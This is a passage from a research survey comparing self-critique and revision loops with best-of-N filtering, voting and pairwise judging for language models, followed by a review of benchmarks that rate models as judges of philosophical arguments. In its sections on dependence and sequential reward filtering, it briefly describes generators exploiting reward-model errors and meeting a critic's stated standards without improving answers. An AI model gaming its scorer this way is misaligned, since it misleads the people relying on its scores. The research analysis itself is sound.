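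Both rates also depend on the prompt and the task. In Zhang's comparison of five revision prompts on BoolQ, the more forceful instructions to switch answers increased spoils more than repairs. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports spoil rates of at most 2.1% on SAT, a benchmark whose solutions are easy to check, and up to 13.25% on two harder benchmarks. It suggests that models may be less likely to spoil right answers that are easy to check. If so, open-ended tasks should have high spoil rates.

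Stronger models may find their remaining errors harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave 500 mathematics problems to each of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek answered 94% correctly and repaired 16.7%. DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so its repair rate is based on about five repairs and is very uncertain. At these rates, revision improves GPT-3.5's accuracy if it turns fewer than 14% of the model's right answers into wrong ones, and DeepSeek's only if it does so for about 1% or fewer.

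Differences between tasks can also make a long loop perform much worse than its first round suggests. Suppose every task starts with a 60% chance of a right answer and c is 0.05 throughout, but w is 0.60 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. In the first round, w averages 0.30 and accuracy rises to 69%, as in the favourable example above. After that, few repairable errors remain, but revision keeps spoiling right answers. Accuracy peaks at about 71% and declines towards 46%, whereas calculating from the pooled rates gives a long-run accuracy of 86%. Wang and colleagues note that gains from repeated rethinking tend to plateau quickly, and differences between tasks are one possible reason.

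### Keeping the better of two drafts

A loop can compare each revision with the old draft and keep whichever looks better. Suppose this check picks the right answer with probability q when one of the two is right and the other wrong. A spoiled answer now gets through only if the check errs, so c falls to (1 − q)c. The check also blocks some good revisions, so w falls to qw. The limit becomes

qw/(qw + (1 − q)c)

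The check multiplies the limiting odds, w/c, by q/(1 − q). A check that is right 70% of the time raises the limit from 50% to 70% in the unfavourable example and from 86% to 93% in the favourable one. A check that is right half the time leaves the limit unchanged and halves the speed of convergence.

Even a useful check makes accuracy rise more slowly at first. In the favourable example, accuracy after one round is 67.5% with the check and 69% without it, and the checked loop overtakes the unchecked one only in the fourth round. The check also requires an extra call each round. It is therefore most useful when the loop turns many correct answers into wrong ones or runs for many rounds.

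With a perfect check, c is zero and the share of right answers after t rounds is 1 − (1 − w)ᵗ(1 − a₀). This has the same form as coverage in best-of-N, with w in place of the chance that a fresh draft succeeds. Accuracy approaches 100% as t grows if every task has some chance of repair.

A gate decides whether to revise the first answer, which avoids the computation of unwanted revisions. Zhang trained gates on features of that answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal-inference task, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gated system stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on data kept apart from its training. The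 results do illustrate that a gate that keeps revision from spoiling correct answers can also keep it from fixing any wrong ones.

### The argument from reach

One argument for revision is that it can produce answers a filter will never see:

1. A filter can return only a candidate that is in its pool.
2. Each candidate is a draw from the generator given the task alone, so a pool of affordable size will almost never contain an answer that is very rare under that prompt.
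3. A revision prompt adds a draft and a comment, which can make a rare answer likely.
4. Revision can therefore reach answers that filtering can't reach in practice.

Suppose a good argument has three parts, and a draft gets each part right 10% of the time, independently. One draft in 1,000 gets all three right, so the chance that at least one of 40 drafts does is only 4%. If a critic instead identifies the parts that are right, and the generator keeps those and rewrites the rest, then by the fortieth draft each part is right with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, and all three are right with probability 96%.

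This advantage depends on leaving finished parts alone. If each revision also spoils a finished part 20% of the time, each part is right only a third of the time in the long run, and all three are right at once 3.7% of the time. The advantage also comes from working part by part, which doesn't require written criticism. A filter that could pick the best version of each part from 40 independent drafts would also succeed 96% of the time. But parts from different drafts of a real argument seldom fit together so easily, because a reply to an objection has to fit the claim it defends. Revision's advantage over filtering in what it can produce is clearest when the parts depend on one another and the critic can tell which of them to keep.

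### The argument from information

A second argument compares how much an evaluator can pass on:

1. Choosing one of 80 candidates passes on at most log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits.
2. A critique that picks out one of 20 sentences, one of eight kinds of fault and one of 30 repairs passes on log₂ 4,800, or 12.2 bits, and a longer critique can pass on more.
3. A message of b bits can multiply the chance of producing a given answer by at most 2ᵇ.
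4. A critique can therefore make much rarer answers likely than a choice can.

Best-of-80 can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 80, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance remains very unlikely. Twenty bits of information allow a factor of about a million, enough in principle to make that answer almost certain. Repeating the original prompt after each rejection gives the generator no new information, so for a given task more retries don't change the share of errors among accepted answers, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also proves. A good comment can lower that share because it changes what the generator is likely to write.

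But these figures are upper limits, and a critic can send 20 useful bits only if it has some information about the good answer. In a self-critique loop, the critic is the same model reading the same task, so its comment adds no outside evidence. The comment can still help by stating something the model could work out but didn't use in the draft. A filter uses its few bits only to pick the best candidate, whereas a critique has room for many mistaken details.

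Reitich tested how the quality of added information affects revision. Two models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. With Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Reitich also asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material produced by another model. These experiments used worked solutions and programming aids rather than critiques, but all of these enter the context in the same way. The results show that a generator may follow bad information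 even when its own answer was right.

### The argument from dependence

The third argument favours filters, because a filter's mistakes don't spread:

1. In best-of-N, a wrong score can cost no more than one choice.
2. A critic's wrong comment can stay in the generator's context for every later round, as in *Self-Refine*.
3. It can therefore steer every later draft.
4. Comments also reveal the critic's standards, and a generator that has read them can meet them without improving the answer.
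5. The critic's later scores are therefore weaker evidence of quality than its first.

If each round adds one comment to the context, and each comment independently has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that none is misleading is 81% after four rounds and 60% after ten. The critic's standards may also be biased. Suppose it adds two points to any draft with a paragraph that replies to objections, however poor the replies, and one first draft in ten has such a paragraph. If revision adds one to every other draft, the average score rises by 1.8 points with no change in quality. A filter with the same bias would overrate the original tenth, which is the over-optimisation problem of best-of-N, but it couldn't add the paragraph to the rest.

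How long the damage lasts depends on the generator's input. In the two-state chain, a spoiled answer has probability w of being repaired in each round, so with w = 0.30 it stays wrong for 3.3 rounds on average. This assumes that each round depends only on the latest answer. Yang and colleagues met that condition by giving the model only its previous answer, but a loop that keeps all its comments violates it. Deleting old comments limits the damage, but the generator may then repeat earlier mistakes. A program can also have a separate judge choose among all the drafts at the end. The generator never receives that judge's instructions, although a judge built on the same model may well share the critic's preferences.

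### Sequential reward filtering

Some methods let a filter's choices influence later drafts without any written criticism. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyse one that they later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses a reward model and a score threshold γ:

1. Give the generator the task and any answers kept so far, and draw a new answer.
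2. Score the new answer with the reward model.
3. If the score is at least γ, add the answer to those shown in later prompts.
4. After n answers, return the one with the highest score, whether or not it was among those shown.

Yu and colleagues' ICML slides give the motive: parallel sampling can't change the distribution it samples from.

One theory treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, called reference policies, learned from different parts of its training data. Answers in the context are evidence about which policy to continue with. Suppose the best policy starts with 5% of the weight in the mixture, and any answer that passes the threshold is ten times as likely under it as under the others. By Bayes' rule, one such answer in the context raises the best policy's weight to 34%, two raise it to 84% and three to 98%.

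Suppose further that the best policy produces a passing answer 20% of the time and an outstanding one 1% of the time, while the other policies produce each at a tenth of that rate. Plain sampling needs about 690 draws, on average, to find an outstanding answer. Sequential filtering needs about 47 draws to collect two passing answers and then about 117 more to find an outstanding one. Keeping more answers can't reduce the average wait below 100 draws, which is the best policy's own average. This limits the argument from reach, because in this model earlier answers can make the generator more likely to use its best policy but can't create a better one.

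The theorem makes the comparison general. Let M be roughly the number of draws that plain best-of-N needs to come within a small margin ε of the target, and M* the number it would need if it could sample from the best policy alone. For any parallel method, there are problems on which fewer than M draws are not enough. Let n̄ be the approximate number of draws needed to collect enough passing answers to identify the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, sequential filtering needs

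- M draws if M ≤ n̄, so it has no advantage on easy problems;
- M* + √(n̄(M − M*)) draws if M > n̄.

With M = 10,000, M* = 500 and n̄ = 100, the second expression gives about 1,475. For very small ε, Yu and colleagues also express the saving as a factor κ. They state that κ is the larger of the best policy's share and e^(−Δ), where e^Δ is the likelihood ratio (ten in the example), but their proof uses the smaller. The algebra gives share + (1 − share)·e^(−Δ), which is 0.145 in the example and matches the ratio of 100 draws to 690.

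The guarantee needs strong assumptions: each task has a single best answer, the model weighs the policies exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and every answer above the threshold points clearly to the same policy. Good research proposals can come from quite different approaches, so the first few answers kept might pull the generator towards one approach and away from better ones. The theorem also defines success by the reward model's scores. Yu and colleagues warn that if those scores are wrong, the method keeps answers that exploit the errors and steers later answers the same way, which is another case of the problem of dependence.

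The tests of sequential filtering used two small Qwen3 models and five sets of mathematics and science questions with known answers. The models generated up to 128 answers per question, with at most three kept answers in the prompt. Sequential filtering was more accurate than best-of-N with both models. It also beat a version that showed the latest answers regardless of score. As the number of answers per question increased, its lead over both alternatives held or grew on two question sets and shrank on the other three. The ranking was the same when all the methods had equal running time.

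Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, changed little for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.97 but dropped at 0.90 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.97 and 128 answers, 383 of the 500 problems ended with three kept answers in the context and 26 with none. For those 26, the method was the same as best-of-N. Showing the three highest-scoring answers instead of applying a threshold worked less well, especially with small budgets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to hard problems, where the top three may all be wrong and showing them reinforces the error.

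In the main experiments, the prompt also told the generator to criticise the earlier answers briefly before solving the problem again, so they did not test filtering alone. When Yu and colleagues removed that instruction in a test on MATH500 and gave all the methods nearly the same prompt, sequential filtering still did best. It also did best with a reward model that gave a weaker signal, but its accuracy then fell slightly at large budgets, which they suspect was due to over-optimisation.

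## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems come with an answer key or a set of tests, so an experimenter can mark every draft, revision and choice as right or wrong. Unlike a final score, these marks show how often revision corrects a wrong answer, how often it spoils a right one, and how often the filter picks a wrong candidate when the pool contains a right one.

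The answer key can also distort an experiment if the method under test uses it. If a self-critique loop stops revising as soon as the key marks an answer right, it can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so part of its apparent success comes from the key.

### Early experiments on self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this leak in several earlier reports of successful self-correction. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its answer with no outside information. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and revision sometimes lowered their accuracy.

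"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also compares multi-agent debate, a form of revision, with voting. In debate, copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. Voting draws several independent answers and returns the most common one. It is a filter that needs no judge, but it requires answers short enough to match exactly. On GSM8K, with nine answers per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting 88.2%. Debate still beat a single answer, so without the voting baseline, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the exchange of arguments.

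Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticised its own solutions and rose considerably when a sound external checker assessed them instead. Most of that gain remained when they prompted GPT-4 again after each rejection without passing on the checker's comments, so on these tasks the checker helped mainly as a filter.

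*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar, 2024) tested how problem difficulty affects the best way to divide a fixed number of answers between revisions and fresh attempts. The model had been trained to revise its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Using all the answers to revise one attempt worked best on easy problems, and a mixture worked better on harder ones. This may be because a first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Choosing the division by difficulty matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

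### Refining every candidate before a vote

A system can also revise each of several candidates and then vote. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, argue that this is a better use of computation than drawing more candidates. Their method draws eight solutions, revises each over four rounds, and takes a vote over the final answers. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and corrects it. With small open models, this beat a vote over eight unrevised answers on most of five mathematics benchmarks, and it usually beat best-of-8 filtering by a separate reward model.

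The largest gain was on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.6% with the reward model and 58.0% with refinement. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and left the other steps in place, the model still scored 55.6%, so rewriting without a critique accounts for 26.0 of the 28.4 points. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.0% with the reward model, 80.4% with refinement but no critique, and 81.6% with the full method, a range of six questions out of 500. Removing the critique also removes 32 model calls per problem, so even the small difference in scores with and without it might come from the extra computation.

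The main comparison is uneven because the full method makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues did not run the vote with 104 answers. They say that they fixed the number of starting solutions but not the computation, and they report the extra amount in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). Compared with best-of-8 using the reward model, refinement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score by 10.7 points with 630 extra TFLOPs. It raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's average by only 1.6 points with 3,132 extra TFLOPs, scoring higher on two benchmarks and lower on two.

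They argue against simply drawing more solutions because the extra ones repeat one another. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, they grouped solutions by the similarity of their text and found about 1.2 groups among two solutions and only 2.5 among 32. The measure is coarse, since solutions to one problem share much of their wording even when they differ at the decisive step. Still, the result is consistent with other evidence that large pools contain few distinct ideas.

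Individual corrections were unreliable, and for some models and rounds they spoiled more answers than they fixed. The final vote limited the damage because an isolated wrong answer is outvoted. In a worked example about an angle, the model had the right answer, 28°, from the first round. The second-round critique objected to the reasoning, which did contain a mistake, but proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The critique prompted a new attempt, which reached 28° without using that equation.

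### Attractors

Over many more rounds, a loop can keep writing without getting anywhere new. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call the place where it gets stuck an attractor, meaning a set of answers that the method is unlikely to leave once it has entered. To find attractors, they had a model summarise each answer in four sentences, grouped similar summaries, and estimated how often an answer in one group led to an answer in another. A set of groups counts as an attractor under three conditions:

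1. From inside the set, the next answer falls outside it less than 10% of the time.
2. From some larger surrounding set, the method ends up inside more than 90% of the time.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

One study tested 27 combinations of three methods, three open models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. The first method was a self-critique loop. The second repeatedly summarised the latest answer and tried again from the summary. The third, recursive self-aggregation, kept twelve answers and repeatedly replaced them with new ones, each written from three of the old. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states, where a state is one answer or, for recursive self-aggregation, a set of twelve. The figure ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% across the combinations and was highest for recursive self-aggregation.

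One problem was to find how many diagonals of a 1001-sided polygon are needed to guarantee that their total length is at least that of the remaining diagonals. One self-critique run began with the right answer, 499,000, and kept returning to it. Another made a different mistake in each of its first three answers. Its fourth answer gave a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case, and every later answer repeated that argument.

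Settling is good when the answer is right, as in the first run, so 53.8% is not a failure rate. Rance and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing pairs of settled runs on the same problem. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one run was in an attractor with only wrong answers, so at least 7.7% of settled runs were stuck on a wrong answer when the model could have reached a right one. Since 74.7% of all runs ended in attractors, escaping the bad ones could add at least 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. In the two-state model, these wrong answers have almost no chance of repair, so further rounds don't help.

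The experiment also tests the claim that revision reaches answers that independent sampling misses. The table gives coverage, which here means the percentage of problems for which at least one of 60 attempts produced a right answer. The main model was GPT OSS 120B. The mixed versions picked at random, for every call, from GPT OSS 120B and two much weaker models.

| Method | 400 olympiad problems | 39 harder problems | 100 games |
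|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| Self-critique loop | 84.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| Self-critique loop, mixed models | 86.3 | 65.0 | 77.3 |
| Repeated fusion | 80.0 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| Repeated fusion, mixed models | 87.2 | 70.0 | 81.3 |

With one model, the self-critique loop found correct answers to about as many problems as independent sampling, with a difference of less than one problem on the set of 39, although the loop also wrote a critique before every revision. Revision may have produced some unusual answers, but it lost about as much by revisiting earlier ones.

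Mixing models made runs less likely to settle early on an answer and raised coverage, most clearly for fusion. On one olympiad problem, GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424. The weaker Gemma model was also wrong but approached the problem differently. Given both answers, GPT OSS identified the inconsistency and reached the right answer two steps later. Because mixed runs settle less readily, they also abandon right answers. The strong model alone had better final accuracy than a fixed mixture, and mixing improved on it only when the weak models gradually dropped out during the run, a schedule that gained 2.2 points on the olympiad problems.

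Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models. Early attractors were much rarer on one other benchmark, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where only 8% to 15% of single-model self-critique runs had entered one by the fourth answer.

### Wrong selections and score saturation

High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write eight programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A single program was right 33.5% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 45.6% of the problems, so perfect selection would have added 12.1 points. A selecting model then read all eight and named the best. Qwen3-1.7B itself chose a right program for 34.7% of the problems, achieving about a tenth of that gain. An 8-billion-parameter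 model chose a right program for 41.2%, achieving nearly two thirds of it.

Voting fails when right answers are in the minority. On hard competition problems, the pool of candidate answers contained a right one 53.3% of the time, but voting scored 25.0%, the same as a single attempt. The 1.7B-parameter selector scored 36.3% after reinforcement learning on mathematics selection tasks. Training helped less with code, which Toshniwal and colleagues attribute partly to tests that let some buggy programs pass.

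A filter's accuracy also depends on how the judge is asked to assess candidates. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared scoring candidates one at a time, from 1 to 10, with showing the judge two candidates together. Single scores led to score saturation, where most candidates get top marks. On one problem, only four of 16 programs were correct, yet twelve received 10 out of 10, and the method returned one that was too slow to pass. Even if all four correct programs were among those twelve, a random choice among the twelve would succeed only a third of the time. On another problem, the only correct program scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10. Pairwise comparison selected a correct program on both problems.

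In the pairwise method, the judge still rates both candidates from 1 to 10. Each win is weighted by the gap between the ratings divided by 9, the largest possible gap, so a 9–3 win has a weight of 6/9. A small minimum weight applies to narrow wins. Each candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. The method first compares every candidate with a minimum number of others, then uses the remaining comparisons on pairs with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because those results are the least certain.

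With 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on CodeContests was 73.3% when candidates were compared in pairs and 66.1% when each was scored separately. Singh and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of model calls, which let the separate-scoring method choose from a larger pool of candidates. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with pairwise comparison and 33% with separate scoring. On 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 79 issues, choosing by separate scores resolved 85, and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 100.

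They also found that repeated fusion loses correct answers. The chance that at least one candidate was correct fell with each round, because new answers replaced correct ones that few other candidates shared. On a recent LiveCodeBench set, pairwise selection reached 76% accuracy with 48 comparisons, higher than fusion's best. On AIME 2025, a competition of 30 mathematics problems, combining the two methods with a filter that kept the best eight of 16 candidates after every second fusion round raised accuracy to 93.3%, and did so sooner than fusion alone.

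### The same verdict as filter and feedback

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, built a competitive-programming system that uses the same written verdicts to rank programs and to guide their revision. They tested it on 456 hard problems. The system starts from an open 36-billion-parameter model and works as follows:

1. Each of up to 16 independent threads writes a program.
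2. The model judges each program eight times, with reasons.
3. If all eight verdicts are favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise the model revises the program after reading one unfavourable verdict, chosen at random.
4. After at most 16 rounds, the system returns the program with the most favourable verdicts from any thread and round. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken verdict can lead to a worse revision.

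A single program was right about 34% of the time and took about 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens per problem, one thread of revisions reached about 49%, and independent programs ranked by their verdicts reached about 45%. Revision stayed ahead at every budget compared but levelled off near 55% at about 500,000 tokens. Sixteen threads with up to 16 rounds each reached 61%, using 7.6 million tokens. New starting points therefore still help once revision has stalled, though here the last six percentage points took about fifteen times as many tokens.

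This is the best evidence here that criticism without outside facts can beat filtering at matched compute, but it depends on unusual training. Before the main training, the model practised judging about 160,000 programs that the experimenters had labelled by running them. At first it accepted too many wrong programs, and practice raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 89%. The model uses no test results to judge programs when the system answers a question, but it learned to judge them from a very large number of test results.

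The judging still limited the filter. In a separate test with an earlier version and eight programs per problem, increasing the number of verdicts from one to eight raised accuracy from 43% to 48%, while a perfect filter would have reached 54%. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the quality of the verdicts, because adding more verdicts helped so little.

### Feedback that brings in new facts

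A test result, unlike a model's criticism of its own work, depends on what the program does when it runs, which the model may have predicted wrongly. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) call feedback grounded when it comes from an instrument that observes the work, such as a test runner or a search engine, and ungrounded when it is a model's opinion. They add that grounded feedback helps only with flaws the instrument can detect; a code style checker, for example, won't find a wrong calculation.

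In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) measured the effect of such feedback on small models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters wrote a program for each of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark. If the program failed the benchmark's tests, the model received the error report and tried again, up to three times. The number of problems solved rose from 76.6 to 94.0, averaged over five runs. In one run that McAndrews followed round by round, 14 of the 17 additional solutions came from the first revision.

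The gain depended on how much the error report revealed. Revision fixed 50% to 67% of undefined-name errors, where the report points to the faulty line, but only 4% to 24% of wrong-result errors, where a report that the result was 3 instead of 5 doesn't explain the mistake. This suggests that the content of the feedback mattered. But the unaided model had one attempt and the loop had up to four, and McAndrews didn't test the obvious filter, which would draw four fresh programs and return any that passed.

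The tests also kept working programs from being revised, since the loop stopped as soon as a program passed. When McAndrews removed that rule, Llama broke 33 of its 76 initially correct programs, and a model specialised in code broke 19 of its 132. Forced revision almost always did more harm than good, even with error reports for the programs that failed.

Li and Shi compared filtering with iterative revision on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4 and the same token budget for every method. Best-of-N used the actual tests to choose among programs, so it returned a correct one whenever the pool contained one. It levelled off at 86.7%, or 13 of the 15 tasks. A loop in which one copy of the model turned test results into a list of defects and another revised the program solved all 15 tasks in all three repetitions. Feedback led to correct programs that the generator had not produced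 in independent attempts, which rarely happened in the self-critique loops of Rance and colleagues.

The gap between the loop and best-of-N is only two tasks. The test results gave the generator the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and the same tests determined the final score, so the generator had seen many of the expected answers. Best-of-N used the tests only to accept or reject programs. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed test report is more useful to the generator than to a filter, but it doesn't show that the finished programs would pass tests the loop had never seen.

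*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) compared score-based feedback with and without written comments. The task was to turn a rough sketch of a web page into working code, and a verifier scored how closely the layout matched the target. In the paper's method, iterative agent decoding, the generator receives the best and worst versions so far and an instruction to improve on the best. A variant adds written comments from a judge. The table gives layout scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 17.9 with a single attempt.

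| Method | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 6 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 19.51 | 19.97 | 19.89 |
| Best-of-N | 21.45 | 24.02 | 25.75 |
| Iterative agent decoding | 24.78 | 25.97 | 26.75 |
| The same, with written comments | 24.66 | 26.61 | 27.95 |

The self-critique loop barely improved after two drafts, and filtering with a good score soon performed far better. Showing the generator which versions had scored best and worst helped most when there were few drafts. This method's lead over best-of-N fell from 3.3 points with two drafts to 1.0 with six. With six drafts, written comments added 1.2 points to the layout score and almost nothing to two other measures, of text and image placement. The verifier's score was also the measure of success in the table, which favours every method that used it. The lead over best-of-N shrank when Chakraborty and colleagues made the score noisier or less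 informative.

They argue that feedback rather than luck in sampling explains the gains, because at a temperature of 0.1 their method kept improving while best-of-N stopped improving after two drafts. But independent drafts are nearly identical at that temperature, so the test puts best-of-N at a disadvantage that a developer would avoid by raising the temperature.

Agents, which act step by step and observe the results, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that web agents with a fixed token budget did better by taking more steps than by sampling several actions at each step and choosing one. Sampling used the most tokens and helped the least. Taking more steps lets an agent look at more pages instead of only making more guesses about the page it is on.

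Extending one attempt eventually becomes a worse use of tokens than starting new ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared longer coding sessions with fresh ones, using between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, and measured progress in Elo points, as used in chess ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a perfect filter picks the best session, the best of 10n sessions beats the best of n with those odds, so fresh sessions gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Continuing a session gained more than that early on and less later. A real filter would make mistakes, so in practice new sessions should become the better choice later than calculated.

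### Tasks without a test

Several of the tools behind these results are unavailable for essays and research proposals. Voting on the final answer doesn't work, because two good arguments rarely share one. There is also no test for when to stop revising, so a judge must decide when a draft is finished. If the judge rejects a good draft, further revision can damage it in the way McAndrews measured. Training a critic is harder as well. The programming system learned from about 160,000 automatically labelled solutions, whereas Cooper and colleagues' collection of hand-rated critiques has 951.

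The quality of open-ended work is a matter of degree, so it is harder to count the answers that revision repairs or spoils. Bilal and colleagues warn that their gains may not carry over to open-ended outputs. McAndrews tried a few text-only pipelines and saw no benefit, but those trials were exploratory and used very small models.

Attractors and score saturation are easier to look for. Rance and colleagues identified attractors from summaries of the answers and needed the answer key only to tell good attractors from bad, so the same procedure would show, without a key, whether a loop keeps returning to one thesis. A judge that gives 12 of 16 proposals full marks has failed to rank them, whatever their quality.

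Outside observation can check some parts of an open-ended task. A search can establish whether a cited result exists, and a pilot calculation can show whether a proposed experiment is large enough, but neither can determine whether the question is worth asking. Li and Shi ran into this limit when they applied their loop to research reports. The first drafts were already 98% accurate on the facts that a search could check, so search feedback had almost nothing left to improve.

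## How well language models judge open-ended work

When no test can grade an answer, researchers can evaluate a model's judgments by comparing them with those of experts. Two projects have done this, one with arguments on philosophical and strategic questions and the other with proposals for AI safety research. Both also measured how much the experts agree with one another, which limits how well even an excellent judge can score.

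### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), around what they call conceptual questions. Nobody can look up or test the answers to these questions, and no accepted method settles them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Cooper and colleagues assume that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, experts may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that its implications about sacrificing one person to save several are a more central problem for it than puzzles about infinite amounts of welfare. They can also agree that those puzzles hardly matter if the text being criticized deals only with finite cases.

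Each item therefore pairs a critique with the position text that it attacks. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality: how central the point under attack is to the position
- strength: how successfully the critique attacks that point
- correctness: how far the critique's claims are true
- clarity: how unambiguous the critique is after careful reading
- dead weight: how much of the text has nothing to do with criticising the position
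- single issue: how far the critique keeps to one issue, which is not a measure of quality
- overall: a judgement of the critique as a whole

Raters often divide a critique's credit differently between centrality and strength. For example, one critique responds to a text recommending approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, by arguing that these voters still have to think strategically. Four raters scored the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94 and its centrality from 0.33 to 0.50, but their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using only the product of the two dimensions when comparing a model with the experts.

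The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches one person's judgement.

### The Aunt Dahlia critique

One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises:

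1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of her beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection fails because the first premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. The moral claim enters with the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her beliefs about what people ought to do. The same experts gave scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique that makes this point.

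Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9. Under "strength", it accepted that the first premise is grammatically descriptive but argued that the belief's content covertly introduces a norm, which it called a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes and consider it fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

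The harm from the mistake depends on the judge's role. A filter that made it would still return the sound critique if that critique was in the pool and scored above 0.9. In a self-critique loop, the failed critique might be the current draft, and the critic would praise it and give the generator no reason to change it. A filter only has to rank candidates correctly, but a loop that stops when the draft is good enough also needs accurate scores. In 2025, only a few frontier models predicted the experts' overall scores with a smaller mean squared error than always guessing the dataset's average, a little over 0.3.

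### Scores on LMCA

The 2025 paper ranks models by a weighted error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a model loses nothing if it orders them as the expert did, the gap between the expert's two scores if it reverses them, and half the gap if it rates them equally. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss at 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.173 for random scoring. Random scoring should lose half the average gap, so the average gap was about 0.35. GPT-5 lost 23% of that, which means it ordered 77% of the pairs correctly if each pair counts in proportion to its gap. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error.

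The current LMCA score, as Epoch AI defines it, is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. If a model's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, dividing its correlation by 0.85 gives an estimate of what the correlation would be if the experts' ratings had no noise.

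The Conceptual Reasoning Index is weighted 60% LMCA, 20% ACCoRD and 20% DTBench. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example by checking that the model never rates "A and B" as more probable than "A". DTBench consists of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

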